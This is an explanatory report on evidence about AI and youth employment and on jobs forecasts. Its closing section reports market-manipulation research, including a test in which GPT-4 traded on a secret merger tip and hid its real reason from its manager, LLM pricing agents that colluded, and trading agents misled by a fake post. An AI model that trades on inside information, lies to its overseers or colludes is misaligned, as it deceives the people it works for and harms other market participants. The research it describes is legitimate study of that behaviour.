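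The comparison group should also be one that AI doesn't affect, which is hard to find. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and AI leads five would-be programmers to become electricians instead. The groups now number 95 and 105. If the exposed group had kept pace with the other, it would also number 105, so the shortfall is 10, or nearly 10%, although only five people changed their plans and all of them have jobs.

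Household surveys represent the whole country but include too few people in narrow groups, such as 23-year-old bookkeepers, to draw many conclusions about them. Payroll records include many more of these workers and arrive within weeks, but they cover only the payroll company's clients. Job advertisements are quick to collect, but AI may have made them less reliable, because employers can now write one with little effort and may not intend to fill the post. A few countries, including Denmark, can link tax records for every worker to surveys of who uses AI.

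### The American payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by β and divided them into fifths.

The researchers found no widespread displacement. Employment across the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, there would have been 110 of them in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. There were 89, which is about 19%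 fewer.

The 19% is a shortfall relative to the comparison group. It does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them, or that 19% are unemployed. Of the 21 workers missing from the 110, ten are missing only because the comparison group grew. Employment among all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in the more exposed ones.

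The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, and it comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. This still counts as displacement if AI caused it. After 2022, the rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson's team cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found signs of more lay-offs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

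Two further results are the best reasons to think that AI caused the losses among young workers. First, experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, which would be odd if demand for these occupations had collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI. Second, the losses vary with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's index, the researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automative use. Augmentative use was not linked to slower growth among the young, and it was linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

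The researchers suggest this is because AI is good at knowledge that someone has written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which client always disputes the invoice. Junior employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for education, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

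Pay has barely changed in response to AI. Trends in base salaries were similar in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs at issue.

### Rival explanations for the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to two papers that date the decline in hiring in AI-exposed occupations to the change in interest rates. It calls the timing of the decline "somewhat surprising", because AI models could do very little in 2022.

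Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Before any adjustments, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates left the gap at 18 points, but this test is limited because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Dropping computer occupations hardly changed the gap, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more than that, and the two teams have not fully reconciled their results.

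Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the 18 points to 9, and adding interest rates and remote work brought the figure to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If employers became less willing to hire recent graduates for some reason other than AI, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic, the lower number is closer to the truth. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. Brynjolfsson's team can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and they treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

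Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30, so roughly 13 of the 30 points reversed the pandemic gain. By November 2022 the two groups were back where they had stood in 2018 and 2019. The exposed group then kept falling for more than three years, while interest rates levelled off and came down. A return to pre-pandemic levels would not explain this further decline.

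A more serious caveat is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew only 2 points less than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024, and the true difference could well be zero. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but different ones in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau counts migrants explain some of the mismatch. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs, because many of them work for small firms that the ADP sample mostly misses.

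*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) describes its results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused. It also reports that its estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. A review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems slightly too strong now that the gap has grown for another year, but the review is right that AI has not been shown to be the cause.

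The timing also matters for oversight. If AI opened the gap, it began doing so with the chatbots of 2023, which any of today's cheap models can match. The gap has grown as models have improved and more firms have bought them, and the payroll data can't separate the effect of better models from that of wider use.

### Young workers in other countries

France has the closest match to the American result. Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris compared permanent hiring in November 2022 and March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that, for people aged 21 to 29, this hiring fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The 20.8-point gap narrows with age, to 3.8 points for the over-50s. Hiring on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1%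 in the least exposed, so employers were not just swapping permanent contracts for temporary ones. The fall in permanent hiring comes to about 75,000 contracts a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*.

A fall in hiring leads to a much smaller fall in employment. Young people in these French occupations are also leaving their jobs less often, with departures down by 23%. If a firm with 100 young employees used to hire 30 a year and lose 30, a 28% fall in hiring and a 23% fall in departures would leave it hiring about 22 and losing about 23. It would shrink by only one or two people a year, even though graduates looking for work would find about eight fewer vacancies.

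The French team also surveyed some 6,000 firms. About 600 called themselves intensive users of AI at the start of 2026. Their hiring of young people had been weaker than other firms' since late 2022, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. But as Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) explains, the survey captured AI use only in 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened. A firm that stopped recruiting juniors in 2023 to save money, and later bought AI to cope with the work, would look the same as one that stopped because of AI. The economists also suspect that remote work made jobs easier to automate, because firms that went remote had to write down their procedures. If so, remote work and AI may both have contributed to the decline in hiring.

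Young workers in Germany have also lost jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Munich found a 14% fall in full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in these occupations since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But total employment rose by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. The 14% figure is not adjusted against a comparison group, so part of the fall could be due to a shrinking generation or longer studies, both of which the ifo researchers mention.

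Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on young people. It classified occupations by how much people in them use AI rather than by what AI could do. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for people aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger fall in proportion. The share of newly hired young people going into occupations with heavy AI use also rose, from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. But an average over 27 countries can hide a decline in a few of them, and Eurofound's young group runs from 15 to 29, so it mixes graduates with school-leavers in jobs such as shelf-stacking. The European Commission, looking at sectors such as finance and information, did find slower growth for people in their twenties (2.4%, against 6.2% for those aged 30 to 54).

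Canada gives the strongest reason not to generalise from the American study. Statistics Canada compared hiring rates in the six months before November 2022 with those in the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in occupations with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those where AI could most easily replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If hiring had fallen proportionally in the more exposed occupations, their rate would have been about 2.6%. In coding-heavy jobs, the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and study co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then.

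AI may still have had an effect in Canada. American tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration affected the country over the same years, and Mehdi says it is hard to tell what role AI played. If tariffs hurt factories and warehouses, hiring in low-exposure jobs would fall and make exposed jobs look safe by comparison. The study also relies on a household survey, which is less precise for small groups than payroll records. An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of exposure.

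### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Studies that sort workers by occupation cannot show whether the employers who stopped hiring are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

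An update of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a widely cited 2025 paper, supports the original's main conclusion. It found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. Young Danes' employment in exposed occupations has fallen, much as in America. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots caused the decline.

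There are two reasons for caution. First, the records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work unsupervised. The French survey, which did find worse hiring at heavy users, ran 15 months later, and this may partly explain the disagreement. Second, about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway. If chatbots changed employment at both kinds of workplace, comparing them would understate the effect.

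The work itself did change in Denmark. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and many took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. A freelance translator sells one task at a time and so lacks the other tasks that an employee can move on to. This may explain the clear losses in freelance writing and translation, where *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research estimating that demand fell by 20 to 50%.

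The American study *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI purchases at 21,559 firms to data on their staff. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Firms that spent little saw no significant change. The heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

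Growth may have led to the spending. A start-up that has just raised money might buy software and hire people in the same year, and would have hired them without the software. The spending data come from customers of Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software and employs two of the researchers. These customers may not be typical. The staffing data come from public professional profiles, which are likely to miss many clerks and call-centre workers.

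Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied 285,000 firms and 62 million workers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at firms that adopted AI while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World's summary. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts track who uses the tools, since people can use a chatbot without a specialist. A firm that recruits AI integrators is probably planning a bigger reorganisation than one that buys subscriptions, so both American results could be correct for the firms they describe.

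Comparisons between firms can also mislead because one firm's use of AI can change employment at another. For example, if one of two accountancy practices with 100 staff each adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins clients from the other, it might grow to 110 staff while the other shrinks to 80. A study of adopters would report 10% growth, and a comparison of the two firms would suggest an even larger gain, although total employment fell from 200 to 190. Comparisons can also mislead if firms that have not yet bought AI already recruit less because they expect to buy it. Employment would then fall at firms that the study counts as unaffected by AI.

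## How to judge forecasts of mass unemployment

A shortfall in the hiring of young people is far from mass unemployment. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment must also assume that AI will become able to do much more of people's work, that employers will adopt it for that work, that lower prices won't increase demand enough to keep the workers employed, and that people who lose their jobs will struggle to find new ones. Forecasters often publish a single figure without stating these assumptions, so two people who seem to disagree about AI may really disagree about how fast companies reorganise.

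### What the main forecasts predict

In the best-known forecast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, so by mid-2030 at the latest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026) cites the claim about entry-level jobs among the warnings that economists doubt. Amodei probably knows more than these economists about what the next models will be able to do, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that his models are powerful.

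His two figures imply job losses of different sizes. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, estimate that about 20% of the American labour force worked in business and analytical jobs at the start of 2025. If half of those jobs were entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would remove about 5% of all jobs. Unemployment was then about 4%, so it would rise to about 9% even if nobody who lost a job found another. A broader definition of white-collar work would raise that figure, but 20% unemployment would require losses well beyond entry-level office work.

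Daron Acemoglu, whom people usually cite for the opposite view, has given less reassuring numbers over time. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu still found Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs unrealistic, but was sure that "10 percent of tasks, 10 percent of jobs, can be done by AI" within ten years. Guggenheim summarises this as 10% job displacement being likely, which is a stronger claim than the quotation supports. In an essay published the same month, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu expected AI to replace less than 5% of work completely over ten years. He has called his 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*.

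NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US* reports that Acemoglu also warns of a worst case, in which American unemployment could triple over the next decade if the country stays on its current course. That would raise the rate from about 4% to about 12%, which is within Amodei's range but on a slower timetable. Quoting Acemoglu as an expert who thinks jobs are safe would therefore be a mistake.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and drawing conclusions about jobs from them requires further assumptions about employers,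 customers and new work.

Karger's team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran the most systematic forecasting survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected American unemployment of 5% in both 2030 and 2050. When asked to assume very rapid AI progress, the economists expected only 6%. Under the same assumption, the AI specialists expected 8% in 2050.

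These unemployment forecasts leave out people who stop looking for work. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 61% in 2030, or to about 59% with rapid progress. Combined with the unemployment forecasts, these figures imply that roughly 58% of adults would have jobs in the main forecast and a little under 56% in the rapid one. That is about six million fewer people in work, although the unemployment rate differs by only one percentage point.

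Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would leave about 10 million fewer jobs in 2050 than slow progress would. They took the 4.2-point difference between the economists' median participation forecasts for the two cases and applied it to 270 million adults. The estimate is for people who would be out of the labour force altogether. American employers lay off more than 10 million people in an ordinary year, but most of them find other jobs. The forecasts are also very uncertain. When the team pooled the economists' individual forecasts for rapid progress, they found a chance of about one in seven that participation would fall below 45%.

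### Whether AI will be able to do the work

Lifland's team changed their minds mainly because METR, in its review of Anthropic, guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's doubling in pace. The team converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and extends recent trends from there. When they extend the trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, AI overtakes the best human researchers between July and September 2027. The date is mid-2028 when they instead extend the trend in developers' own reports of how much AI helps their staff.

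METR's estimate is loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved both ways within a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that in December 2025 the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his prediction back to around 2030 because progress seemed slower than he had expected. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, the speed-up that METR later estimated had a chance of under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

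This group openly revises its forecasts when the evidence changes, as forecasters should. But its dates have shifted by years in twelve months and could shift again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of the 2027 milestone for AI researchers somewhat below 50%.

The economists in the survey were much more cautious. On average, they gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They gave 47% to moderate progress and 39% to slow progress. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Agents already often finish software tasks of that length, four years early. The scenario also covers robots and research, and it counts an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, so it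 has not fully come true. Still, 39% now looks too high, and the economists might well give rapid progress higher odds if asked again.

Testing frontier models might not change economists' forecasts for jobs very much. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. If Karger's team is right, a regulator could test every frontier model thoroughly and still not know which jobs forecast to believe.

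Tests based on paid work come closest to showing whether AI can do what employers pay for. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, then had other professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

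The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, along with the files the original freelancer received. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. The results differ so much from GDPval's mainly because the tasks are different. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends in a document or something similar, whereas a freelance project can take a person days, and one corrupted file can make the whole delivery worthless.

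These scores are about a year old, and today's agents are considerably better. But the gap between doing tasks and doing a whole job was still evident in late 2026, when OpenAI and Epoch AI tried agents on their own staff's work. Anyone who quotes a test score to support a jobs forecast should say whether it measures performance on tasks or on a whole job.

### How fast employers will use it

The economists are cautious mostly because of what they expect of employers. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, they often pointed, like Narayanan and Kapoor, to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, or with 24% if AI progress is rapid.

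Acemoglu's example is speech recognition. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years. The company changed hands, it aimed the product at the wrong market, and the product didn't work well with other software. Offices have the same compatibility problem when they try to connect a chatbot to a 15-year-old claims database.

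The strongest reason to expect faster adoption is competition from new firms. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists competition from AI-first businesses among the concerns of people who are alarmed about jobs. An established insurer may need ten years to reorganise its claims department, but a new insurer that never hires claims clerks only has to win customers. AI can also write some of the software that connects it to older systems, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. Both points suggest that the history of electricity is a poor guide to the exact timing of AI adoption, though regulators, customers and courts will still slow some firms.

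In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu turned his view of adoption into a number with a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from exposure scores and kept only the tasks that AI could do profitably within ten years. These made up about 5% of all tasks, according to Walsh, writing for MIT's business school. Karger and colleagues report that Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over ten years. This implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks (5% × 14% = 0.7%).

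The formula is a sound first approximation, but its result depends almost entirely on the two inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from exposure scores but made more generous assumptions about adoption and profitability. They estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and even the low end of that range is seven times Acemoglu's estimate.

Acemoglu chose his inputs when the leading models were chatbots that helped people with one step at a time. Agents can now do long pieces of work alone, and he told Guggenheim that their acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. If AI could profitably do 10% of tasks, the productivity gain would double to 1.4% over ten years. If the average saving also rose to 40%, because nobody had to supervise the work, the gain would be 4%. But in June 2026 Acemoglu was still giving Fortune (2026) figures of about 5% of tasks and a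 gain of 0.55%.

The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which the more optimistic economists in the survey expected to matter most. A low estimate of productivity gains also doesn't imply that few workers will be displaced. If AI took over 5% of tasks and employers cut staff in proportion, one worker in 20 would lose a job whether the saving was 14% or 40%. A small saving could even be worse for workers, because prices would barely fall and customers would have little reason to buy more.

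### Whether customers will buy more

When production gets cheaper, an industry loses jobs only if its sales don't grow enough to make up for it. Economists measure how much sales respond to price by the elasticity of demand. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if it is 1.5.

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 30% in an industry and competition brings prices down to match. With an elasticity of e, sales grow by a factor of 1.3^e. Each worker now produces 1.3 times as much, so employment changes by a factor of 1.3^e ÷ 1.3, or 1.3^(e−1). At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 12%. At 1.5 it rises by 14%, and at 1 it stays the same.

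A forecaster who knows only that AI speeds up a kind of work by 30% can't tell whether that work will employ fewer people, because employment also depends on how much demand rises when the work gets cheaper. Demand for processing insurance claims probably rises little, since cheaper processing doesn't cause more accidents. Demand for software may rise more, because many businesses want programs that they can't currently afford.

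Prices may not fall as much as costs. If the firms kept their prices unchanged and took the saving as profit, sales would not grow and employment would fall by 23%, whatever the elasticity. Jobs lost in one industry may also be replaced elsewhere in the economy. If prices do fall in line with costs and the elasticity is 0.5, customers spend 12% less on the product and can spend that money on something else that people make.

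All this assumes that the industry still needs people to produce more. When AI can do the whole job, a firm can meet extra demand by adding computing power instead of staff, so even very elastic demand saves no jobs. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, forecasters disagree most deeply about whether AI will reach this point. Some expect it to settle into helping workers, as earlier technologies did, while others expect it to keep improving until it can do nearly all paid work. Forecasts of mass unemployment therefore do depend on frontier capability, and on much more of it than the current job losses among young workers seem to require.

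### Whether people will find other work

Unemployment depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find new ones. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate is steady at s/(s+f), where as many people find jobs as lose them. The cases below use round numbers for illustration.

| Case | Lose a job each month (s) | Find a job each month (f) | Steady unemployment |
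|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1% | 25% | 3.8% |
| A further 10% of workers displaced over ten years | 1.08% | 25% | 4.2% |
| The same 10% displaced over two years | 1.42% | 25% | 5.4% |
| The same 10% over two years, with slower job finding | 1.42% | 15% | 8.6% |

The same number of people lose their jobs to AI in the last three cases, but the effect on unemployment ranges from barely noticeable to severe. This is the basis for Korinek's concern about speed. Job finding also matters more than you would think from most public forecasts. If f fell to 15% and AI displaced nobody, unemployment would be 6.3%, higher than with rapid displacement and normal job finding.

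With f at 25%, AI would have to displace about 43% of all workers in two years for unemployment to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast. Over five years, AI would have to cause slightly more job losses than there are workers, so some people would have to lose their jobs to it more than once. If f fell to about 13%, displacing 10% of workers over two years would be enough. A forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment is therefore mostly a forecast that people won't find new work, and Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs doesn't establish that they won't.

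People might well take longer to find work. Thousands of redundant claims clerks would apply for the same few office jobs, and AI might be taking over those jobs too. Employers who stop recruiting without dismissing anyone lower the rate at which people find work (f) but don't change the rate at which they lose it (s), which is close to what the Bank of Canada found in exposed occupations. However, Brookings points out that studies of AI and jobs look at existing occupations, so they miss any new ones that AI creates. Nobody knows how many there will be, and past job creation isn't a reliable guide if AI can also do the new work.

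NDTV cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that AI could force 11 million American workers into new careers by 2035. That is about 100,000 people a month, less than a tenth of the usual number of lay-offs and discharges. The total is manageable if those people find work as fast as others do. But changing career usually takes longer than changing employer, and a clerk who becomes a care assistant on two-thirds of the pay would still count as having found work.

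The formula also describes a steady state, so unemployment would gradually fall once the displacement stopped. For a forecast to the end of 2028, the formula is best used to check whether the quoted numbers are consistent with each other.

### Signs to watch for by the end of 2028

Among these forecasts, only the AI Futures Project's falls due before the end of 2028. Amodei's runs to mid-2030, the nearest survey forecasts are for 2030, and Acemoglu's run to the mid-2030s. Until then, a reader has to look for signs that would be likely under one forecast and unlikely under another. A wider gap for young workers is not very useful for this. As Transformer notes, even Amodei's prediction implies an early phase with fewer entry-level hires and some redundancies, and so do much milder ones. Better signs are:

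- Agents complete most freelance-style projects to a client's standard, in fields well beyond software. If they still fail at most of them in late 2028, the AI Futures Project was wrong about white-collar work.
- Generative AI assists with far more working hours. A straight line from 2024 to the economists' figures for 2030 passes through about 8% at the end of 2028 in their main forecast, and about 19% in the rapid one.
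- Experienced workers in exposed occupations start to lose ground, which the American payroll study had not found by mid-2026. A fall in their employment, especially through lay-offs, would mean that AI was replacing more than textbook knowledge.
- Employment falls in exposed industries even as their prices drop and their sales grow. This would suggest that demand can't keep up with automation.
- People who lose jobs in exposed occupations take much longer to find work. Given the arithmetic above, a fall in f from 25% towards 15% would be the most worrying sign of all.
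- Output per hour speeds up. The economists expected growth of about 2% a year to 2030, or 3.2% with rapid progress, and the latest American figure is 2.1%.

Developers could supply evidence on which tasks AI agents can complete and how much people use them. The rest of the evidence has to come from employers and statistical offices, however closely a government monitors frontier models.

A recession could produce some of the same signs, because people take longer to find work in any downturn. But it would also hit builders and waiters, whose jobs AI can hardly do yet. If finding work became harder mainly in occupations exposed to AI, while output per hour grew by 3% or more, AI would be the more likely cause.

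A calm labour market at the end of 2028 would be evidence against Amodei's forecast but wouldn't disprove it, because the forecast period would still have about 18 months left. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% between the start of 2008 and October 2009, and few forecasters predicted it.

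## How to test whether AI systems manipulate markets

Researchers can test how AI systems behave in a market by putting them in a simulated one and recording what they do. This is easier than testing a forecast of unemployment, which can take years to prove wrong. In such tests since 2023, AI agents have traded on inside information and lied about it, and have fixed prices with one another. It is much less clear how often they would do so in a real market, and most of the misconduct doesn't seem to require a frontier model.

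### Three cases and the problem of intent

People use "AI market manipulation" to mean three different things. A person may use AI to deceive a market, for example with a fake photograph of a disaster. An AI agent may break rules, without being told to, to reach a goal its owner set. Several AI systems may also collude without being told to. The fake photograph is plainly manipulation, but the other two can happen without sending other traders a false signal, as when an agent breaks insider-trading law by trading on a secret tip.

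When a person spreads a fake photograph, intent is no harder to prove than it was before AI, because the person knew the picture was false, hoped to profit from it, and used the software as a tool.

The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks the rules without being told to. Honest traders cancel orders all the time, so to prove spoofing, prosecutors look for messages or patterns showing that the trader never meant the orders to go through. If a fund tells an agent to earn as much as it can and the agent starts trading like a spoofer, the fund's managers may not have intended it. Any reasoning the agent wrote out is an unreliable guide to why it acted, and simpler learning programs produce no text.

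Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, point out that antitrust enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Trading programs can collude without either, so there may be no agreement to find. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, imagine merchants who ask a chatbot whether it would lead them to collude, get a reassuring answer and let it set their prices. Customers in this example pay more even though every merchant acts in good faith. GPT-4 gave the same reassurance when the researchers asked, yet it kept prices high in their experiments.

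Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by judging conduct on its effects. The European Union's market abuse rules cover orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whether or not anyone proves intent. A court can also hold a firm responsible for the software it chose to run. Daniel Glad, an antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, took this position in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance." It is still unclear what should happen to a firm that took reasonable care but whose software colluded anyway.

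### When a person deceives a market

On 22 May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter through accounts that looked official. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. It recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

Ten years earlier, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post was a single sentence, written without AI. The index fell by about 1% and again recovered within minutes. In April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs turned a steep loss in the index into a gain of more than 3%. The gain disappeared once the White House denied the report, which seems to have started with someone misreading a television interview.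 The report was probably a mistake rather than manipulation, but it moved the market far more than the Pentagon image did.

None of these events needed a frontier model. How far prices moved seems to have depended on whether traders trusted the source and how much the news would have mattered if it were true. A better image generator helps a little with gaining trust, but it doesn't change how much the news would matter. AI could do more harm in small markets, where fewer people check a rumour and a forger can try many of them. It could also help hackers take over trusted accounts. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, stressed cyber risk from frontier AI in an August letter to finance ministers.

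Enforcement cases also tend to involve simple tools. In 2025 Aleksei Andriunin, founder of the cryptocurrency firm Gotbit, pleaded guilty in an American court to wire fraud and conspiracy to manipulate markets. His firm had used trading programs to create false volume in its clients' tokens, so that outsiders would think the tokens were in demand. Gotbit began selling this service in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

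A newer possibility is that the deceived trader is an AI agent. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) showed that a single fabricated post could mislead AI trading agents. The person behind the post does not need to place any orders, because the agents place genuine ones. A surveillance team looking for fake trades would therefore find real trades by firms that had done nothing dishonest. However, the experiment replayed past data for one portfolio and did not model how the agents' own orders would move the price, so it can't show how large a fall such a post would cause.

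### When an agent breaks the rules

The best-known test of an agent's honesty in finance dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage the portfolio of an invented firm. The firm was doing badly, and its manager wanted better results. GPT-4 then received a tip about an unannounced merger. The setup made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4 made the trade in about 75% of runs. In about 90% of those runs, it hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers had not told it to use the tip or to lie. It made the trade less often when they reduced the pressure.

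In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran this test in October with seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Anyone can download these models, and none is at the frontier. Each model saw a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about a merger. The researchers used four sets of instructions, ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the organisation or a low risk of getting caught. They ran each combination of model, instructions and pressure 100 times, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone.

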